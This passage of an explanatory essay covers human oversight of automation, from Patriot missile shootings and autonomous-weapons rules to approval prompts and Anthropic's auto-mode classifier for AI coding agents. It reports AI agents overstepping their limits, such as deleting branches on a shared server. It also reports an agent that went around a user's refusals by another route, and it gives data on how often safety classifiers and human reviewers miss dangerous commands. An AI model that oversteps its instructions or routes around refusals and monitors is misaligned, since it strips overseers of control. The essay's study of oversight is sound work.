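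That label overstates how much the operators' trust in the machine was to blame. A person with 15 seconds, a misleading display and little training may check as carefully as possible and still find no reason to object. More time might not have helped if the display stayed wrong. In the earlier model, the problem was more with *d*, the chance of spotting the harm, than with *a*, the chance of responding in time. When *d* is close to zero, requiring consent prevents the harmful action only if the person fails to answer, and a crew that believes a missile is coming towards it is likely to answer. Cummings had already found in laboratory work that people tend to approve a computer's recommendations even when the system is unreliable.

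How much the shootings show about vetoes depends on how each crew was operating its battery. Cummings and colleagues treat the two shootings together. Mitchell and colleagues write that Patriot "often" ran at level 6, so it may have been running at another level during either shooting. If either crew ordered its own launch, that shooting was a failure of management by consent. The shootings are therefore firmer evidence about bad information than about the choice between management by consent and management by exception.

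### When there is no time to ask

Supporters of supervised autonomy point to attacks that arrive too fast, or in numbers too large, for a person to approve each shot. Suppose an operator needs ten seconds to approve each interception and twelve missiles will hit a ship within a minute. Under management by consent, the operator can approve at most six interceptions. The 2012 directive allowed supervised weapons to defend crewed bases, ships and vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks", but it excluded people as targets.

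This argument is sound for a ship under missile attack, where management by consent could kill the crew if the operator failed to respond. It doesn't apply to a drone searching for targets to attack, because that drone can usually wait. The argument is also weaker when the thing under attack has nobody on board, yet the 2023 revision extended the favourable treatment to this case. According to Breaking Defense, supervised weapons that protect unmanned vehicles no longer need the special review by senior officials that the directive requires for many autonomous weapons, provided they target equipment and not people. Zachary Kallenborn, who studies drone warfare, told the magazine that this made it easier to develop an armed robot dog. Losing a robot while waiting for approval is far less serious than losing a ship's crew, so acting without approval needs another justification, perhaps the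 mission that the robot is carrying out.

Critics reply that a human is on the loop in name only if the operator has neither the time nor the information to use the veto, as may have happened with Patriot. The operator also faces the double bind that Dekker and Woods described: an early objection lacks good evidence, but waiting for evidence may leave no time to object. Cummings and Mitchell's management-by-exception group scored highest, but they thought the approach might not be feasible for releasing weapons, because the consequences of a mistake are so serious. They considered it more suitable for reconnaissance.

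A defender of supervised weapons can answer that the operator's most useful decisions come earlier. A crew can choose where and when to switch the weapon on, limit what it may fire at, and switch it off when friendly aircraft are due. These controls don't require anyone to react in the last 15 seconds, but they work only if the crew learns in time that friendly aircraft are coming and nothing important changes after the weapon is switched on. The F-16's ground collision system can do without a person's judgment because the terrain is mapped and doesn't move, and an unnecessary pull-up does little harm, whereas an air-defence missile has to tell friend from enemy and nobody can undo a hit.

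### Rules still to be written

The US directive sets policy only for the US armed forces and does not ban autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch has urged the Pentagon to make its reviews transparent and limit waivers, and also wants national law and an international treaty. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues that the definitions need an update, as the Pentagon pushes to put AI into weapons while people still disagree about what an autonomous weapon is.

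On 21 November 2026, countries meeting at the United Nations in Geneva agreed to spend two years developing international rules on autonomous weapons. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that the rules could be legally binding or optional. About 100 countries had wanted binding rules quickly, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026).

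Before the meeting, Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries had proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. The effect of such rules would depend largely on how they defined "control". A supervised weapon could qualify if the operator had the power to override it, even with only a few seconds to do so, but many existing air defences would not qualify when firing automatically if control meant approving each target.

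The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member countries. They decide by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, calling the agreement to continue a "significant achievement", although the UN secretary-general had wanted negotiations on a binding treaty to begin in 2026. Activists accused military powers such as Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language. They also said that armed drones able to strike targets independently were already in use in a few conflicts, though not yet widely.

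## AI agents that ask first and agents that act first, 2025–2026

A crew supervising an air-defence missile may have only seconds to object. A programmer supervising an AI agent (an AI system that uses software tools to reach a goal) usually has longer, but may face dozens or hundreds of decisions a day. The agent asks for each decision with a permission prompt, which lets the user allow or refuse a single action.

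Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, worked this way by default until August 2026. Suppose a programmer asks it to "clean up old branches", separate versions of the project's code that nobody needs any more. Claude Code asks to run a command that lists the branches, and the programmer approves. It then asks to run a command that would delete a dozen of them. If the programmer refuses or doesn't answer, the branches stay. This is management by consent. Under management by exception, the agent would delete the branches unless the programmer was watching and interrupted it.

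The request is adapted from Anthropic's log of its agents' mistakes. In the version in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent tried to delete branches on a shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. A prompt would have shown the command, but the user would still have had to notice that it affected the server. The Boeing 757 pilots had the same difficulty when their automation did more than they expected.

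### How often people refuse

Users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They may still have reviewed the prompts carefully, since most were probably for safe, routine commands. If one action in a hundred were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval, which fits Billings' view that a request for approval has to concern something that matters to the person. People can also reject a plan because they would prefer a different design, so the two rates partly measure different kinds of objection.

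Many users had reduced or turned off permission prompts. As of June 2026, 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for typed system commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. Billings had warned that pilots find ways around tedious requests.

Anthropic calls the loss of attention "approval fatigue", and some practitioners notice it in themselves. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". People tend to overstate their own diligence, so the real figures are probably worse.

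Some developers who are careful about an agent's code are less careful about its actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure for the other developers was 67%, a difference that could be due to chance. Code review can miss harmful actions, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished code.

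Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers more careful. Among those aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those unaware of any. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

Developers who inspected "diffs", which show the changed lines, were more careful about several types of risky action, including destructive commands. A diff gives them something concrete to check, and Billings proposed showing pilots a similar preview of a new clearance.

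### The swapped prompt

Anthropic also tested human review with 1,053 paid testers, whom a research vendor recruited for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving the command did no damage. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 (89%) of the same 1,053 commands.

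Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people. Anthropic doesn't report how the vendor timed the swap, and people who reached 50 prompts may have clicked through them quickly from the start. Still, fatigue probably explains much of the drop, since practitioners describe experiencing it themselves.

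In the earlier model, the chance of spotting the harm (*d*) was 0.136. If every tester answered the prompt, the chance of a response (*a*) was 1, and management by consent let 86.4% of the dangerous commands through. Management by exception would let through the same share if people spotted the harm just as often while watching. After 50 prompts, the share let through is about 95%. Waiting for approval protects users while they are away, but a user who wants the work finished will eventually come back and answer.

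The study compared human approval with a machine check. No group watched the agent and could interrupt it, so the study can't show whether management by consent works better than management by exception. Such a group might have stopped more than 13.6% of the commands, or almost none.

The testers were also not working on their own projects. A programmer with months of work on the computer has more reason to read a command that might erase it. The true refusal rate may therefore be much higher, though it would have to be more than six times the measured rate to match the machine's.

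In this experiment, the automated check let 116 dangerous commands through, and testers refused only six of them, so adding human review after the check would have helped very little.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026, in which users did have something to lose. Its safety system had flagged these sessions for review, and an AI model graded the harm in each. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those under the automated check. Serious harm here starts at about the level of deleting rows from a database that a live service depends on.

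The comparison is weaker evidence than it looks because it covers only flagged sessions. Suppose there were 10,000 sessions of each type, and the safety system flagged 100 manual sessions and 300 automated ones. About six manual sessions and seven automated ones would then contain serious harm, so manual approval would look slightly safer. Users also chose which mode to work in. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, so the manual sessions may have involved riskier work.

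### A machine that gives the approval

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, except where users or administrators had fixed another setting. In October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. In auto mode, most approvals are made by a classifier, an AI model that decides which proposed actions to allow and which to block.

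Claude Code can read and search files without a check by the classifier. It can also edit files inside the project, where programmers can review and undo the changes. The classifier checks most other actions, including system commands and changes outside the project. It is given the user's requests and the agent's proposed action, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision. It would block the branch deletion, because the request was vague and the deletion can't be undone. The agent then receives the reason and looks for a safer way to finish the task, or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval.

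For the user, auto mode is mostly management by exception, since an action that the classifier allows goes ahead if the user says nothing. The agent still needs approval for its riskier actions, but the classifier gives it instead of the user. If the agent asks the user about an action that the classifier has blocked, the user is back to management by consent, and the action stays blocked if they say nothing.

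The classifier has a similar role to Taylor's assistant, who found the exceptions for the manager. The assistant reported all of them, but the classifier sends its objections to the agent first, so the user may have to deal only with those the agent can't resolve.

People don't necessarily become stricter when a machine narrows what they have to review. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of its 18 actions, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond its instructions. One group had to approve or deny every action. For a second group, a model allowed eight actions and referred the other ten, including all seven that went too far, to the participant. The second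 group approved 46% of those seven, compared with 40% in the first group.

People in a third group wrote their own rules in advance, but in 114 of the 140 rules they chose to have the assistant ask them each time. They then approved 67% of the overreaching actions it asked about.

Some of these approvals may have been sensible. Most people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many travellers would welcome. Yan also described each action the same way in all three groups, and a prompt explaining why the model had flagged an action might have made people more careful.

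Dekker and Woods found that alarms in air traffic control can come too early or too late. That problem only partly applies here, because the classifier checks an action before it happens and most programming tasks can wait for a decision without harm. But somebody still has to decide how readily the classifier should flag an action.

Anthropic's classifier has a quick first stage that leans towards blocking and a slower second stage that reconsiders whatever the first has flagged. In tests on 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions, the first stage alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, while the two stages together blocked 0.4%. In a session with 200 harmless actions, the first stage alone would cause about 17 needless stops, and the two together about one. But adding the second stage also raised the share of harmful actions that the classifier missed, from 6.6% to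 17% in a test on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. Fifty-two cases are too few for a precise rate.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

The alarm problem remains when no single action looks dangerous. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, the most common reason developers gave for stepping in, cited by 65%, was that an agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Only 34% had stepped in because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. A classifier that looks for dangerous actions may do little about an agent that takes only safe actions but builds the wrong thing. The programmer can interrupt early, perhaps before the agent's approach is clear, or wait and have more work to throw away.

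Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But Willison (2026), in a post also called *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got past it, and asks for more independent confirmation of its safety. His request is reasonable because, although outside companies ran some of the tests, Anthropic published the results and has a commercial interest in agents that can work for hours without stopping.

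### From approving to interrupting

Experienced users had begun to give up approving each action well before the default changed. In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of Claude Code use. New users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while people with at least 750 sessions did so in more than 40%, according to the online wiki jc-aiwiki. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the agent's stretches of work between user messages), compared with 5% for newer users.

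This looks like a move from management by consent to management by exception. The rise in interruptions is modest, though, and The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* concludes that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Part of the shift may also reflect people changing a default they had never liked, as Anthropic suggests in its study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), reproduced in The Greek Courier. The interruption figures also don't show how many harmful actions people stopped. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% said they interrupted or redirected agents while they worked, but 40.2% said they let agents run with little active monitoring.

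A newer scale of autonomy, by Feng and colleagues, defines five levels by what the user does: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An approver manages roughly by consent, and an observer by exception. Wu and colleagues planned to use these levels in their survey, but people who tested the questions found the levels difficult and slow to interpret. The team replaced them with a simple five-point scale from close supervision to independent work.

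On that scale, differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in how much autonomy an agent received, while differences between activities such as testing, planning and security work explained 2.1%. Given the National Research Council's rule about risky tasks, one would expect activities to matter more. For most types of action, developers on safety-critical systems, where a failure could injure someone, reported approving without close review more often than other developers did.

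### What overseers need

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising AI agents weakens the abilities that supervision requires. Users have to follow long records of an agent's work, judge each step as an expert would, and keep approving prompts so the work can continue. They also get less practice doing the work themselves. If developers then train agents on approvals from tired users, the agents may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to approve without careful checking.

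The argument is that attention fades within a session and that skill is lost over months. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment supports only the first claim. For the second, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi rely largely on research into other uses of AI and automation. They don't claim to have tested their full set of remedies together.

Some of those remedies would change what people review. An agent could finish a sensible unit of work and present all its changes in one diff. For risky decisions, users could record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation. Other remedies would change the job itself, with measures such as compulsory breaks, rotation between tasks, and regular practice without AI.

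They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether the overseer catches them, much as Anthropic's vendor did with its swapped prompt. This would reveal fading attention before a real error did. But overseers may resent such checks, as Billings warned pilots might. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, which employers could misuse.

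Salerno and colleagues propose that each prompt show whether the user can undo the action and how. They also want users to be able to reject a whole approach as well as a single action. After one interviewee refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and carried on by another route, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still complying with the refusals. The researchers also warn designers against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because a user who keeps clicking "allow" may just be tired.

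Reversibility is also central to the advice in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which came out of a meeting of researchers, companies and government institutes. Casper and colleagues think people cannot approve every action as agents take on longer tasks. People should instead make decisions at points chosen according to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Casper and colleagues support a mix of approving actions beforehand, monitoring them as they happen and reviewing them in batches afterwards.

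The Singapore Consensus also recommends relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. This is sensible for actions that people can undo, but a good record is less reassuring for rare and irreversible ones. Thousands of successful file edits are little evidence of whether an agent should delete a live database. Airline crews also came to rely on their takeoff warnings because the warnings had long been reliable.

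Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require human oversight of AI systems that the law classes as high-risk, but it leaves room for both management by consent and management by exception. Overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse a system's output, and to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar control. A person who manages by exception needs all of these powers. Under Article 14, overseers should also stay alert to automation bias, but that alertness is harder to build into a product than a stop button. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who knew about the risks were no more careful with their approvals.

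These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the obligations for high-risk systems, as the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. Under the amended *Article 113* of the EU AI Act, they apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as some systems for recruitment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in certain products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I. An ordinary programming agent would probably fall outside both groups unless someone used it for one of those purposes.
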